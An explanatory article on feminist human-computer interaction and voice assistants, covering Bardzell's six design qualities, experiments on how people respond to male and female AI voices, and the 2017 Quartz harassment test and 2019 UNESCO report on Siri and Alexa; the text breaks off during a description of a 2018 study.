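# Feminist human-computer interaction and the gender politics of voice assistants

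## Feminist human-computer interaction and voice assistants: the basics

Human-computer interaction (HCI) studies how people use computers and how to design computers for them. Feminist HCI uses feminist theory to criticise existing designs and to make new ones. Shaowen Bardzell, then at Indiana University, named it and set out its programme in 2010. Researchers and designers who take this approach ask whom a product serves, whom it leaves out, and how it shapes the people who use it.

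A voice assistant is software that takes spoken requests and answers in a synthetic voice. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, Amazon released Alexa in 2014, and Google's Gemini now does similar work on Android phones. Each has a persona, the character that a company gives a product through its name, voice, wording and stated personality. By default, most early assistants had a feminised persona, meaning a name, voice, manner or role that people associate with women. Feminist critics saw these assistants as an unusually clear case because gender was audible in every reply.

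### From wake word to spoken reply

People usually activate a voice assistant on a speaker or phone by saying a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". The microphone stays on, and a small program on the device compares the last moments of sound with the pattern of that phrase. When the match is close enough, the device records the request and, on many products, sends the recording to the company's servers. Lowering the threshold for a match means users have to repeat themselves less often, but it also makes a similar-sounding word on television more likely to start a recording. The wake word is often a name, so users encounter the assistant's persona from this first step. Anyone who wants Alexa to turn off the lights has to say a woman's name, unless somebody has changed the setting, whereas "Hey Google" names only the company.

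Speech recognition then turns the recording into text. A model trained on many hours of transcribed speech computes which words most likely produced the sounds, and it makes more mistakes with accents and ways of speaking that were rare in its training recordings. The persona plays no part in this step, but whoever picks the recordings also picks, in effect, the people for whom the product will work well.

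The assistant then chooses a reply. In the design that Siri and Alexa used through the 2010s, a program matches the text to one of a fixed list of requests and extracts the details it needs. For example, "Set a timer for ten minutes" becomes the request *set timer* with the duration *ten minutes*, and the software starts the timer and fills in a ready-made sentence. Much of the assistant's persona comes from its answers to remarks that don't ask for a task, such as "How old are you?" or an insult. Staff write these answers in advance, often several for each remark, and the software plays one of them.

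With a language model, nobody writes the assistant's replies beforehand. The model generates each reply piece by piece, each time assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text based on the conversation so far. Staff shape the persona indirectly, by writing standing instructions that go to the model with each request, training it on examples and ratings of good replies, and adding filters that block some outputs. A product can also use a model for conversation and prewritten lines for subjects where the company wants predictable answers.

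Generated replies are harder to criticise than staff-written ones. A critic can quote a staff-written line, and the company can delete it the same afternoon. A generated reply is one of many the model could have produced, so a single bad answer proves little about the rest. To show a pattern, researchers have to give the system the same remark many times and count how often the bad answers occur. Fixing the problem is also less direct, because the company has to change the instructions or the training and then measure the effect.

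Last, text-to-speech software turns the written reply into a synthetic voice. Older systems joined short pieces of one voice actor's recordings; newer ones use a neural network that learns from such recordings and can produce sentences the actor never spoke. The persona is easiest to hear at this step, because the company picks the voice, adjusts its pitch, pace and intonation, and makes one voice the default. Some recent assistants skip the written text and use a single model that takes in sound and produces sound, so the wording and the tone of voice come from the same computation.

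### Bardzell's argument

In *Feminist HCI* (2010), Shaowen Bardzell argued to the researchers and designers at CHI, the field's main conference, that feminist concerns had reached their work only piecemeal. Some researchers had studied women's work with household calendars and to-do lists, and others had looked at how men and women differ in accepting new technology. She argued that the field lacked an account of how feminism applies to the everyday work of interviewing users, building prototypes and testing them.

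Her main complaint is about the word "user". Usability was still at the centre of HCI, and its methods aimed at findings that hold for everybody, such as general laws about how fast people point at a target. Evaluators balanced the numbers of men and women in their tests but knew little about whether differences between men and women should change the design, so the field's central concept "remains genderless". When the user has no specified gender, culture or body, designers still have to imagine somebody, and they imagine whatever seems normal to them.

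Bardzell draws on third-wave feminism, which gathered strength in the early 1990s. Its writers treat femininity as something that media, institutions and everyday behaviour construct, rather than as a given fact about women. This separates feminist HCI from gender HCI, a strand of the mid-2000s whose researchers measured how men and women differ in using software such as spreadsheets. Gender HCI researchers start with two groups of users and ask what each needs, while a feminist designer in Bardzell's sense also asks how products help to create those groups. On that view, a helpful machine with a woman's voice both reflects an idea of women and is one of the sources of that idea.

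The theory of knowledge behind Bardzell's paper is feminist standpoint theory, which holds that people always know things from some position in society, and that some positions are better places to start an inquiry than others. In a society that men dominate, women end up in certain roles and learn things there that men mostly do not. The person who does a family's washing, for example, knows things about clothes that the people who only wear them do not. Standpoint theorists therefore begin research from the experience of women and other people at the margins, where assumptions that pass unnoticed elsewhere are easier to see. Many people would accept that knowledge depends on position, but the claim that the margins are a *better* starting point is more contentious, and Bardzell adopts it from the theorists without much defence. For HCI, it means treating "marginal" users as people to learn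 from rather than as exceptions to design around.

She then distinguishes two uses of feminism in design. Critique-based contributions analyse existing designs and processes to expose their unintended consequences. Generative contributions use feminism during the design process to help identify needs, suggest solutions and supply criteria for judging a prototype. A critique-based study of a voice assistant might show that its default voice ties service to women, while a generative project would build a different kind of assistant and find out what it is like to use. Bardzell thought that critique was already doing well in neighbouring disciplines. She wanted HCI, a field of people who make things, to develop the generative kind, and wrote that feminism has more to offer than "pointing out instances of sexism after the fact".

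### The six qualities

Bardzell proposed six qualities of feminist interaction design: pluralism, participation, advocacy, ecology, embodiment and self-disclosure. The idea of describing a design by its qualities came from Löwgren and Stolterman's book *Thoughtful Interaction Design*. Bardzell concedes that none of the six is unique to feminism, but says that having all of them together marks a design as feminist. Her examples are household goods, phones and websites, so the qualities need some adapting to apply to voice assistants.

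Pluralism is the quality of designs that resist any single or universal point of view. Pluralist designers pay attention to cultural difference and treat people at the margins as a source of ideas. Bardzell's negative example is Whirlpool's "World Washer", a washing machine designed around one model of what clothes are and how people wash them. In south India it destroyed saris, which are fragile and often have great emotional value for their owners. Her positive example is Rangoli, a phonebook for people in rural India who read little. Its designers studied how villagers kept numbers in paper notebooks, then gave each contact a colour and an icon so that users could reach anyone on the list with two button presses. The designer of a voice assistant could ask whose idea of a polite helper the persona follows, and who would find it servile, cold or rude.

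Participation means valuing processes in which users help create and evaluate a design. It rests on the view that one knower cannot stand in for another. Bardzell argues that much of what a designer needs to know comes only from continuing conversation with particular people, unlike a laboratory result, which any competent scientist is expected to reproduce by following the same procedure. She wants such conversation to supplement usability tests. Her model is the Scandinavian movement of the late 1960s and 1970s that brought workers into the design of workplace systems. For voice assistants, participation raises the question of whether secretaries, receptionists or carers, whose manner these products borrow, had any say in how the assistants talk.

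Advocacy means that designers should work for political emancipation while questioning their own authority to decide what a better society is. This questioning is needed because designers who build on what people want now preserve the status quo, including whatever is harmful in it, while designers who work against those wants impose their own values on everyone else.

Voice assistants show how hard this is to escape. Suppose a company finds that most of its customers prefer a woman's voice. Making that voice the default would please them but strengthen the link between women and service, while choosing another would overrule them because of the designers' view of what customers ought to like. Bardzell's partial answer is participation, which spreads the decision over many people. That helps with the charge of arrogance, but the participants may well share the customers' preference, which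 would leave the designer with the same choice. *Searching for Structure*, Charlotte Reinhardt's study of how HCI researchers bring gender into design, describes another approach, which Breslin and Wadhwa call queer design. Designers leave norms unstated so that users can create or disrupt them. An assistant of this kind might have no voice until its owner chose one, but someone at the company would still have drawn up the list of voices. Designers who practise advocacy therefore have to ask what change a persona should bring about and who agreed to it.

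Ecology means judging a design by its effects on everything and everyone around it, at every stage of the design process. These effects include how people adapt to the things they have made, which Bardzell illustrates with an early twentieth-century kitchen cabinet. For a voice assistant, the obvious question is who else is in the room when it answers and how it affects them.

Early HCI researchers modelled the user as a processor of information, more or less a mind without a body. Bardzell uses the term "embodiment" for the correction to this view. By 2010 the field had already begun to take bodies and situations seriously, but she wanted it to consider gender identity, sexuality, pleasure and emotion too, and the different ways in which women and men experience the same interaction. Embodiment matters for voice assistants both because the assistant's voice suggests a body that the product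 does not have and because users' bodies affect how they sound. So a designer could ask what sort of person listeners picture behind the voice, and whether the speech recogniser works for people with a stammer or an aged voice.

The last quality, self-disclosure, concerns the ideal user that every design projects. Bardzell mentions the tax program TurboTax, which suits people who know about as much tax law, and have about as complicated an income, as its makers assumed. She accepts that no such program can suit everybody, but argues that software also presses its users to become the people it is for, setting aside the rest of them. Self-disclosure is the extent to which a design lets users see these assumptions and pressures, so that they can define themselves differently.

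Bardzell's example comes from her own shopping on Amazon, which recommended goods based on what customers had bought and browsed. Recommendations often had a link marked "Fix this recommendation", which showed the earlier purchase or viewed item behind the suggestion. The customer could then rate that item, mark it as a gift, or tick a box marked "Don't use for recommendations". Bardzell, who studies gender and sexuality, had bought books for her research, and her Amazon start page, which she opened on a computer in her office, had begun to fill with erotic fiction and photobooks. The link let her correct what Amazon had inferred about her.

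In this story, customers get an explanation and a chance to object. Bardzell says that the link exposed the algorithm, which is generous, since customers saw only the one purchase that had triggered it. Voice assistants often fall short of even this modest standard. A settings menu lets users change the voice but does not explain why the company chose the default or what kind of listener it had in mind. A designer who took self-disclosure seriously would ask how users could find that out.

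### The papers of 2011 and the framework since

Two papers followed in 2011. Shaowen Bardzell and Jeffrey Bardzell turned from designed objects to the conduct of research. As HCI took on social change, it also took on moral aims, which raised the worry that researchers with a cause would do worse science. The Bardzells drew on feminist work in the philosophy of science on how values, data collection, interpretation and social consequences affect one another. They argued that feminist social scientists had found ways to pursue scientific and moral aims together with equal rigour, and they outlined a similar method for HCI. Jennifer Rode proposed a theoretical agenda. According to *Searching for Structure*, Rode held that gender and technology shape each other, and that HCI researchers should therefore bring gender into the foreground.

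*Feminist HCI* became a routine citation in the field. In a 2020 analysis, researchers took 70 published texts that cite Bardzell and sorted the citations by purpose, using a scheme that the linguist Nigel Harwood had developed from interviews with academics about why they cite. The texts mostly gave Bardzell credit or cited her paper to tell readers where a topic stood. The researchers found little evidence that anyone had explicitly used or extended the framework. There were exceptions. In 2016, Catherine D'Ignazio and colleagues applied feminist HCI to breast pump design, and Casey Fiesler and colleagues applied it to a fan-fiction archive that a largely female community built for itself.

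*What We Talk About When We Talk About Frameworks in HCI* (Fang, Yatani and Hornbæk, 2026) searched all 7,075 full papers from the CHI conferences of 2015 to 2024 and kept the 615 in which the word "framework" is prominent. Only four of these engage with feminist HCI. Three use it to guide a study or interpret its findings, and one uses it to help build a new framework. Even so, feminist HCI was the second most reused framework, after contextual integrity, a theory of privacy. Of the 615 papers, 336 proposed a framework of their own. HCI researchers evidently prefer making frameworks to reusing them, which has limited the uptake of Bardzell's framework and nearly everyone else's. The count of four is probably low, because the search relied on authors' own wording and would miss a paper that applied the six qualities but seldom used the word "framework".

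Feminist HCI seems more influential among researchers who write about equity. *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) covers 202 papers and lists feminist HCI among the main frameworks those papers use, along with social justice and ableism. Its acceptance varies by region, however. *Legitimizing, Developing, and Sustaining Feminist HCI in East Asia* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that funding agencies in the region often sideline such research as less technical than work on productivity, that feminism itself is politically sensitive there, and that junior researchers have few senior colleagues to turn to. Interest is still growing. A lunch for about 30 people at the 2025 CHI conference in Yokohama led to a reading group with 102 members.

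Researchers have also applied the six qualities to software that runs on language models. *OpenBloom* (2026) describes a tool of the same name that turns articles on reproductive health into questions for the reader, with the aim of reducing stigma. Its makers used Bardzell's qualities to interpret what they had built. They intended the question format to support pluralism by inviting readers to explore a subject instead of giving them an authoritative correction. They judged that the tool only partly achieved this, and that the same gap between intention and implementation limited its advocacy. On embodiment, they concluded that questions can invite people to reflect on their bodies without making them disclose anything, but that the instructions to the model would need more work to keep bodies and feelings in view. They were using the framework to critique a finished tool, whereas Bardzell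 had hoped to see it used more often during design.

One reason may be that the qualities are hard to put into practice, which other researchers have also said of gender frameworks in HCI generally. *Beyond the Command* (2021), on the design of "social machines", calls Bardzell's principles a great starting point but says they give designers no model of the relationship between human and machine.

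## Experiments on how people respond to male and female computer voices

Most companies that gave their assistants women's voices said that customers prefer them. Daniel Rausch, who ran Amazon's smart-home business, told Business Insider in 2018 that his team had done research and found a woman's voice more "sympathetic" and better received. A Microsoft spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal in 2017 that the company wanted Cortana to be helpful, supportive and trustworthy, and that a female voice was the stronger choice for that. Neither statement included data. Clifford Nass, the Stanford researcher whose experiments began this line of work, had given the companies some academic support in 2011, when he told CNN that a female voice everybody likes is much easier to find than a male one.

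The claim that customers prefer a woman's voice is vague. It could mean that they pick that voice from a menu, rate the assistant more highly after using it, believe what it tells them, or treat it better. In the experiments, these responses often don't occur together. Even a well-established preference would not settle whether a company should design for it, which is the difficulty Bardzell raised about advocacy.

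### The Stanford experiments

In 1997 Nass, Youngme Moon and Nancy Green published an experiment on whether a voice alone would make people apply gender stereotypes to a computer. Forty people each took a lesson from a computer that spoke with a recorded male or female voice. The subjects included computers, stereotyped as masculine, and love and relationships, stereotyped as feminine. After a test, a second computer, again with a male or female voice, reviewed the session and generally praised the first one's teaching. The male and female voices spoke the same words, and the experimenters removed every other hint of gender.

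Participants rated the female-voiced computer a better teacher of love and relationships than the male-voiced one, but a worse teacher of technical subjects. They found the female-voiced reviewer less friendly than the male-voiced one. They also thought the teaching computer was more competent when the reviewer praising it had a male voice. Afterwards they denied that a computer's voice would make any difference to them.

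Forty people is a small sample. If twenty hear each voice, the difference between the groups must be at least about nine-tenths of a standard deviation for an experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. That is very large by the standards of psychology. All three results went in the direction the researchers had predicted, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate its size.

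A second worry was that the voices were recordings of people, so listeners may have been responding to the recorded speaker. Eun Ju Lee, Nass and Scott Brave addressed this in 2000 by using text-to-speech that was obviously artificial. Participants faced dilemmas with two choices, and the voice argued for one of them. The female voice influenced people's opinions less than the male one, as Liu (2024) notes in *Exploring Gender Biases in Language Patterns of Human-Conversational Agent Conversations*. Women went along with the female voice more than men did, and men went along with the male voice more than women did.

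Nass and Byron Reeves explained results like these with a theory known as "computers are social actors". Everyone learns rules for dealing with other people, such as being polite to someone who has just helped. Some of these rules are stereotypes, such as expecting a man to know more about machines. A few cues, such as speech or a typically human role like teacher, are enough to trigger the rules. People then follow them without considering that the computer has no gender. The theory does not require anybody to believe that the computer is a person. The denials of 1997 fit it well, since people who apply a rule without thinking will not remember doing so.

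If the theory is right, any assistant with a recognisably male or female voice will trigger gender stereotypes, whatever its maker intends. The early experiments also undermine the companies' argument, because they found no general advantage for the female voice. It did better on one kind of topic and worse on another, and it was less persuasive. But these experiments can show only a limited amount about Alexa or Siri. Participants attended a single laboratory session when talking computers were a novelty, and the computer taught them or argued with them, whereas home assistants mostly set timers and play music.

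### What users call their assistants

By 2021 the companies were denying that their assistants had a gender. Siri described itself as "gender-less, like cacti and certain species of fish". Apple told developers not to call Siri "she" or "he", and Google gave similar advice about its Assistant. Amazon said in its guidelines that Alexa had no gender identity, in a passage that began "Alexa isn't a person, but she has a persona".

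Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021), in *Alexa, Google, Siri*, compared these claims with how users write. They collected 39,123 English-language reviews and forum posts, used a program to work out which noun each pronoun refers to, and counted how often people called each assistant "she", "he", "it" or a singular "they". Singular "they" was rare for every assistant, at 3 to 5 per cent.

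| Assistant | Where people were writing | "she/her" | "he/him" | "it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Amazon reviews | 70% | 0% | 27% |
| Alexa | Google Play reviews | 77% | 0% | 20% |
| Alexa | Reddit forum | 75% | 0% | 20% |
| Google Assistant | Google Play reviews | 37% | 6% | 55% |
| Google Assistant | Reddit forum | 11% | 4% | 80% |
| Siri | Reddit forum | 81% | 6% | 11% |

All three assistants had a female voice by default in US English, so the voice cannot explain why users called Google's product "it" so much more often. The obvious difference is the name. Alexa is a common women's name and Siri is a Scandinavian one, while "Google Assistant" combines a company name with a job title.

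To find out what else might lead people to treat the assistants as human, Abercrombie and colleagues asked each of them the same 100 questions, such as "Do you have kids?" Two annotators marked every answer that expressed feelings or claimed something only humans do. Google Assistant gave such answers 47 per cent of the time, Alexa 22 per cent and Siri 12 per cent. Yet Google Assistant was the one users most often called "it", and Siri, which avoided most personal questions, was the one they most often called "she". This suggests that an assistant's name affects the gender people give it more than its conversation does.

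The wording of the answers was close to neutral. The assistants' vocabulary was almost equally close to lists of male and female words. When the researchers compared the style of the answers with dialogue from film scripts, all three assistants were very slightly closer to female characters than to male ones (0.81 against 0.79 for Alexa, on a scale where 1 is identical). With 100 short answers from each product, neither test could detect subtle differences.

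Three products are too few to separate the effect of a name from that of their other differences. The program that matched pronouns to nouns may also have linked "she" to "Alexa" more readily because Alexa is a woman's name. Some users had no doubt switched Siri to a male voice, though nobody outside Apple knew how many. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 81 and 11 per cent. The pronouns don't show whether users liked having a "she" to talk to, but they weaken the companies' denials, because people heard a woman and the companies had chosen the name and voice that led them to.

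People assign gender even to chatbots without a voice. Users typically see ChatGPT as male, according to Trinity College Dublin's *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (2025), but they can come to see it as female when its supposedly feminine abilities, such as emotional support, are prominent. An assistant's role helps to determine which gender people perceive, so making one seem neutral is harder than just changing its voice.

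### Preferences and ratings

In a 2020 survey by Amanda Cercas Curry, Judy Robertson and Verena Rieser, described by Abercrombie and colleagues, a majority said they would prefer a robotic or gender-neutral voice to a recognisably male or female one. This seems to weaken the case for a female default, but the voices were hypothetical, and people may judge a voice differently once they hear it. In Liu's preliminary findings, people who interacted with an actual agent preferred the female agent as an option but evaluated it less favourably than the male one. Liu suggests that the male agent benefited from being unusual and that people expected more of the female agent.

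Given that result, a company could test several voices and truthfully report that most customers chose the woman's, even if those customers thought less of the assistant they had chosen. The result also suggests that the companies' argument is circular, because people who have spent years with female assistants come to expect one, and that expectation then appears in market research as a preference.

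The most direct test of an overall preference is Videira and DeAndrea's August 2026 study, *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine...*. Participants evaluated AI assistants that appeared female or male and performed a stereotypically feminine or masculine task. The study measured credibility, which it defined as a combination of competence, trustworthiness and goodwill. Female assistants had no overall advantage. Participants rated the assistants they perceived as very feminine the most credible of all on feminine tasks and the least credible of all on masculine ones. The task made no difference to the credibility of assistants that seemed masculine.

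Nearly thirty years after Nass's experiment, people still found the female helper more or less credible depending on the subject, while they found the male helper credible whatever the task. These results suggest that a company wanting one voice to be credible for every task would do better with a man's. If it wanted an assistant for shopping lists and the family calendar, a woman's voice would work better, so the choice would depend on the company's idea of women's work.

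A weakness of the design is that the experimenters controlled whether an assistant appeared female, but not how feminine each participant perceived it to be. People who perceive an assistant as very feminine may also hold stronger views about what women are good at, in which case part of the pattern reflects the participants and not the assistant.

Other studies have found no effect of gender on ratings. For the 2019 master's thesis *Gender and Style Effects in Voice Assistants*, Polatoğlu had 93 adults use four assistants with male or female voices and an assertive or a friendlier manner, and found no significant difference in trust, likeability or persuasiveness. A sample of that size could easily miss a modest effect. A small sample does not explain the similar result in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), which describes an experiment with 1,157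 people. Participants read about an AI manager, described as female, male or without a stated gender, that either did or did not select them as the best player in a game. The manager's gender had no effect on how fair, trustworthy or competent people thought it, or on whether they would work with it again. Whether the manager had picked them mattered most.

An earlier experiment, reported in Cui and Yasseri's *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025), had a different result. It also put participants under a manager who chose one player for an award. They showed no strong preference by gender at first, but after the manager's decision they were more sceptical of female AI managers, particularly if they had not won. Most market research would miss a bias that appears only after a disappointment, because testers just listen to a sample and say whether they like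 it. Such a bias could still affect home assistants, which often disappoint users by mishearing requests.

### Money, exploitation and persuasion

In a study published in autumn 2026, researchers at the University of Limerick measured a choice that, unlike a rating, cost participants money. According to Landymore (2026), in *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents*, 189 people worked on office tasks in virtual reality with AI assistants and then divided real money between themselves and the assistants. One assistant was an ordinary text chatbot, another was a desk robot with no face or movement, and the other two were human-like figures named Johan and Johanna, who sat beside the participant. All four ran on the same language model.

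Johan and Johanna both earned significantly more than the desk robot, but Johanna received 10.25 per cent less than Johan for the same work. Tilo (2026) reports in *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds* that both women and men paid her less. Participants did not trust Johanna significantly less than Johan or give her significantly less credit for the work. In interviews they said they had no preference between male and female attributes and spoke in favour of fairness. If the researchers had only used questionnaires about trust, they would have concluded that gender made no difference.

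Participants also saw Johanna as less human-like than Johan, which may be part of the explanation, since the human-like figures generally earned more than the robot. This is odd because earlier research, according to Trinity College Dublin's summary, has usually found that people perceive female bots as more human-like than male ones. Because the experiment used only one Johan and one Johanna, it is hard to rule out that the designers made a more convincing man. Testing ten different pairs of figures would have settled that better than adding participants.

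The study's setting also differs considerably from using a smart speaker at home. Johanna had a body, a name and a seat in the office, so the pay gap cannot be attributed to voice alone. Users do not pay Alexa for each task. The closest equivalents at home would be patience and courtesy, which the experiment did not measure.

This kind of effect can occur even when the computer has no body. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can do better by betraying a partner who cooperates. Each partner had a label with its gender (female, male, non-binary or neutral) and whether it was a person or an AI, and the partners did not differ in any other way. When the label presented an AI as a woman, participants were more likely to exploit it, by expecting it to cooperate and then betraying it, than when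 the label presented a person as a woman. They also distrusted male-labelled AI partners more than male-labelled humans.

The players applied the familiar stereotypes of the obliging woman and the untrustworthy man to the machines, but treated them more harshly than they treated people. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the social-actors theory, which holds that people treat machines as they treat people. Users may therefore stereotype a feminised assistant without the restraint they would show an actual woman. Whether they then treat women the same way is a separate question, and much harder to test.

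In contrast to these findings, the largest of the 2026 studies, by Busby and colleagues in PNAS, found no meaningful difference in persuasion between male and female voices. About 4,300 US adults received phone calls from an AI. Even if only half of them were in the comparison, with about 1,075 hearing each voice, the study would probably have detected a difference of an eighth of a standard deviation. Any advantage the male voice had in the 2000 experiment has either shrunk to very little or never extended to ordinary phone calls.

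Of all these studies, the phone experiment comes closest to using a home assistant in that people had only the voice to go on. It is less similar in that it tried to persuade people, which voice assistants seldom do. The result does not support the fear that a woman's voice carries less authority, and it removes one commercial reason for companies to prefer any particular voice.

### Why the results differ

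Some of the disagreement comes from what participants could see. A visible body seems to strengthen the response to gender without being necessary for it. In *Visual Anthropomorphism*, AI managers presented in text drew the same ratings whatever their gender, but according to the paper's title, evaluations shifted once the managers had a human-like appearance. The Limerick gap also concerned visible figures, and the phone study, with no figure, found no gender effect. But the Prisoner's Dilemma players reacted to a label alone, and voice alone has had effects elsewhere. In a 2024 experiment by Angel Hsing-Chi Hwang and colleagues at Cornell, the gender of an AI teammate's voice changed the dynamics of teams in which one gender was outnumbered, as Lab Manager reports in *Working alongside an AI teammate encourages participation from women*.

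Results also depend on what is measured. When asked for their views, people tend to describe the principles they would like to hold, and the Limerick participants did so while paying Johanna less. Experiments on behaviour are better at detecting what people won't admit to or haven't noticed. Their results aren't all damning, however, because they include persuasion, which counts as behaviour in the sense that it doesn't depend on what people think of the caller.

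The machine's task may best explain how people respond to its gender. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (2022), a review of research on humanoid robots, includes a 2018 study in which a female robot collected more donations than a male one. In Limerick, people gave less money to the female machine. The reason for giving may account for the difference, since asking for charity fits a stereotype of women as caring, and earning a wage beside a colleague does not. The review also includes mixed findings on trust. In one experiment from a 2020 paper, people trusted male robots more than female ones, while in another the robot's gender made no difference.

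Almost all of these experiments are also limited by being short. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Humanlike AI* describes a study of human-like agents, also called Johan and Johanna, in a virtual workspace, where users felt surprise and amazement at meeting them. People don't feel that way about a speaker they have had at home for years. Utz (2026), in *Tool or Social Actor?*, surveyed active users of conversational AI four times, starting with 618 people and ending with 485. At any one time, whether people saw the AI as a tool or as a social actor was linked to how credible they found it, through their enjoyment, their sense of its presence and how intelligent it seemed. Whether they mainly typed or spoke was not linked to credibility in this way. The links did not hold when the survey tracked the same individuals from one round to the next. Utz did not compare male and female voices.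 A study that did so over years, in people's homes, would test the companies' claim much better than anything they have cited for it.

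## Siri's replies to insults and the 2019 UNESCO report

In the mid-2010s, an iPhone owner who told Siri "you're a bitch" might hear "I'd blush if I could", a reply Apple had written in advance. UNESCO used the line as the title of a 2019 report. *I'd Blush if I Could* argued that feminised assistants teach people to expect obedience from women and to tolerate abuse of them.

### The Quartz test of 2017

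In February 2017 Leah Fessler, a journalist at Quartz, sexually harassed Siri, Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana and Google's Assistant on the Google Home speaker, and wrote down their replies. She based her categories on the Linguistic Society of America's definition of sexual harassment: questions about gender and sexuality, sexualised insults, sexual comments, and sexual requests or demands. She also repeated remarks to see whether the answers became firmer.

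| Remark (February 2017) | Siri | Alexa | Cortana | Google Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're hot" | "How can you tell?" | "That's nice of you to say." | "Beauty is in the photoreceptors of the beholder" | A joke about hot data centres |
| "You're a bitch" | "I'd blush if I could" | "Well, thanks for the feedback" | A remark that this would lead nowhere | An apology for not understanding |
| A request for sex | "You have the wrong sort of assistant" | "That's not the sort of conversation I'm capable of having" | "Nope" | Did not understand |

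Cortana often answered with a web search, which sometimes led to pornography. Siri told Fessler to stop only after she had called it hot or sexy eight times in a row. To test whether repetition alone had triggered this, she told Siri "You are a giraffe" over and over, and it never asked her to stop.

Fessler's most useful comparison was between the assistants' replies to harassment and their replies to other serious remarks. When she said she was suicidal, all four assistants gave her a helpline number. Google Home told her that rape is never okay, and Apple had worked with Stanford researchers on Siri's answer to "I was raped". The companies could evidently write a serious reply when they thought a remark deserved one. Fessler wanted Siri to call harassment unacceptable and offer a link to advice. Amazon's spokesperson told her that Alexa's answers were meant to discourage insults "without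 taking on a snarky tone".

This was one journalist's test, and she decided for herself which replies counted as flirtatious or evasive. She had no male persona for comparison, so she could not show that the companies wrote meeker lines because the assistants sounded like women. But her main finding did not need a large sample, because the answers were prewritten and hearing a line once was enough to show that the company had included it.

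Amazon gave Alexa a "disengagement mode" for sexually explicit questions in spring 2017, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple under fire for Siri's responses to sexual harassment* (2017). That December, Fessler's follow-up in Quartz, *Apple and Amazon are under fire for Siri and Alexa's responses*, quoted an Amazon representative as saying the company was trying not to perpetuate "negative stereotypes of women". Around the same time, a petition on the social network Care2 asked Apple and Amazon to make their assistants push back. By April 2019, Siri answered the old insult with "I don't know how to respond to that", and Alexa answered some sexual questions with "I'm not going to respond to that". The UNESCO report mentions both the Quartz test and the petition as reasons for the changes, but the petition came too late to have prompted Alexa's first change, which Amazon attributed to customer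 feedback.

### What the UNESCO report argued

West, Kraut and Chew (2019) wrote *I'd blush if I could* for the EQUALS Skills Coalition, which aimed to help women and girls gain digital skills and was led by UNESCO and the German government. Most of the report is about education, but the second of its two "think pieces" is about voice assistants.

West and colleagues begin their argument in the UNESCO report with the overwhelmingly male teams that built the voice assistants. They think the sexist lines came more from oversight than from prejudice, because few people on those teams were likely to notice anything wrong with the lines.

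West and colleagues write that people give curt orders to a woman's voice, which obeys in the same pleasant tone however they speak. Safiya Umoja Noble, a professor at the University of Southern California, calls such commands "powerful socialization tools" that teach children in particular what to expect of women. To explain the psychology, West and colleagues cite Calvin Lai, a Harvard researcher on unconscious bias. In Lai's account, the associations people form depend on how often they encounter them, so every request to Alexa adds another pairing of "woman" with "assistant", and people eventually see actual women as assistants and penalise those who don't act that way.

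When an assistant answers a sexual insult with a joke or thanks, users also learn that the insult was acceptable. West and colleagues expect users to hear the assistants' frequent mistakes as a woman's mistakes, which they see as another harmful lesson. They also suggest that when Siri passes hard questions to a web browser, people learn that women refer complex matters to a higher authority, because browsers have masculine-sounding names such as Safari and Explorer, though few iPhone owners probably think of Safari as a man.

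Most of the report's 18 recommendations follow from this diagnosis. It recommends that companies stop making assistants female by default and ask users to choose a voice during set-up, without labels such as "chipper" and "assertive", which Samsung had used for the female and male voices of its assistant Bixby. Companies should also test whether customers would accept a machine gender that is neither male nor female, and hire and promote more women in technical roles. Assistants should tell people at the start that they are not human, and respond flatly to requests for sexual favours with something like "no" or "that is not appropriate". In 2019, assistants mostly replied to insults as if they had not understood them.

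West and colleagues want governments to pay for audits of bias in these products, teach girls advanced digital skills and use their purchasing to demand a balance of male and female assistants. They also want users to be able to switch assistants easily, and cite the European Union's rules on moving personal data as a model.

The writer Ian Bogost, whom West and colleagues quote, doubted that better replies could achieve much. He thought the sexism lay in making software both a woman and a servant, and Alexa remained both after Amazon rewrote its replies. On this view, the default voice and the servant role matter more than how an assistant answers insults, and the critics of 2017 had won the concession that was easiest to make.

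### Where the evidence stops

West and colleagues document the products' design well. All four leading assistants launched with only a female voice. In early 2019 Alexa and Cortana still had no full male alternative, and Siri was female by default in 17 of its 21 languages. Harassment was common. Robin Labs, which made an assistant for drivers, found that at least 5 per cent of its interactions were sexually explicit.

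Other evidence in the report is weaker than it looks. In a survey by the software company LivePerson, 8.3 per cent of respondents said they could name a female leader in technology. When asked, half of them gave a name, and a quarter of the names given were Siri or Alexa. West and colleagues take this as a sign that people confuse assistants with real women, but about one respondent in a hundred gave such an answer, and some of them were probably joking. The report also says, based on the Quartz test, that Siri responded more provocatively to men's sexual requests than to women's. But Fessler seems to have made all the requests herself, so the difference must come from their wording rather than the speaker's gender.

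West and colleagues infer that the products affect how women are treated. They support this with Noble's and Lai's expert opinions, general research on bias and a father's blog post saying that Amazon's speaker was making his child rude. Straight after Lai's prediction, they write that it "demonstrates" that technology can widen gender inequalities, though a prediction cannot demonstrate this. They are more careful in their second recommendation, where they call for studies of how far gendered assistants influence the behaviour of men and women, which suggests that the answer was not yet known.

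### How systems answered, and which answers people preferred

Cercas Curry and Rieser, two computer scientists at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, repeated Fessler's exercise more systematically in *#MeToo* (2018). They started from 360,000 conversations between American customers and chatbots that university teams had built for a competition, and estimated that about 4 per cent contained sexually explicit remarks. They based 35 prompts on these remarks and put them to eleven existing systems, including Fessler's four, to a model of their own and, for comparison, to six chatbots made for sexual conversation. Two annotators sorted the 689 replies into categories such as joking, refusing and flirting.

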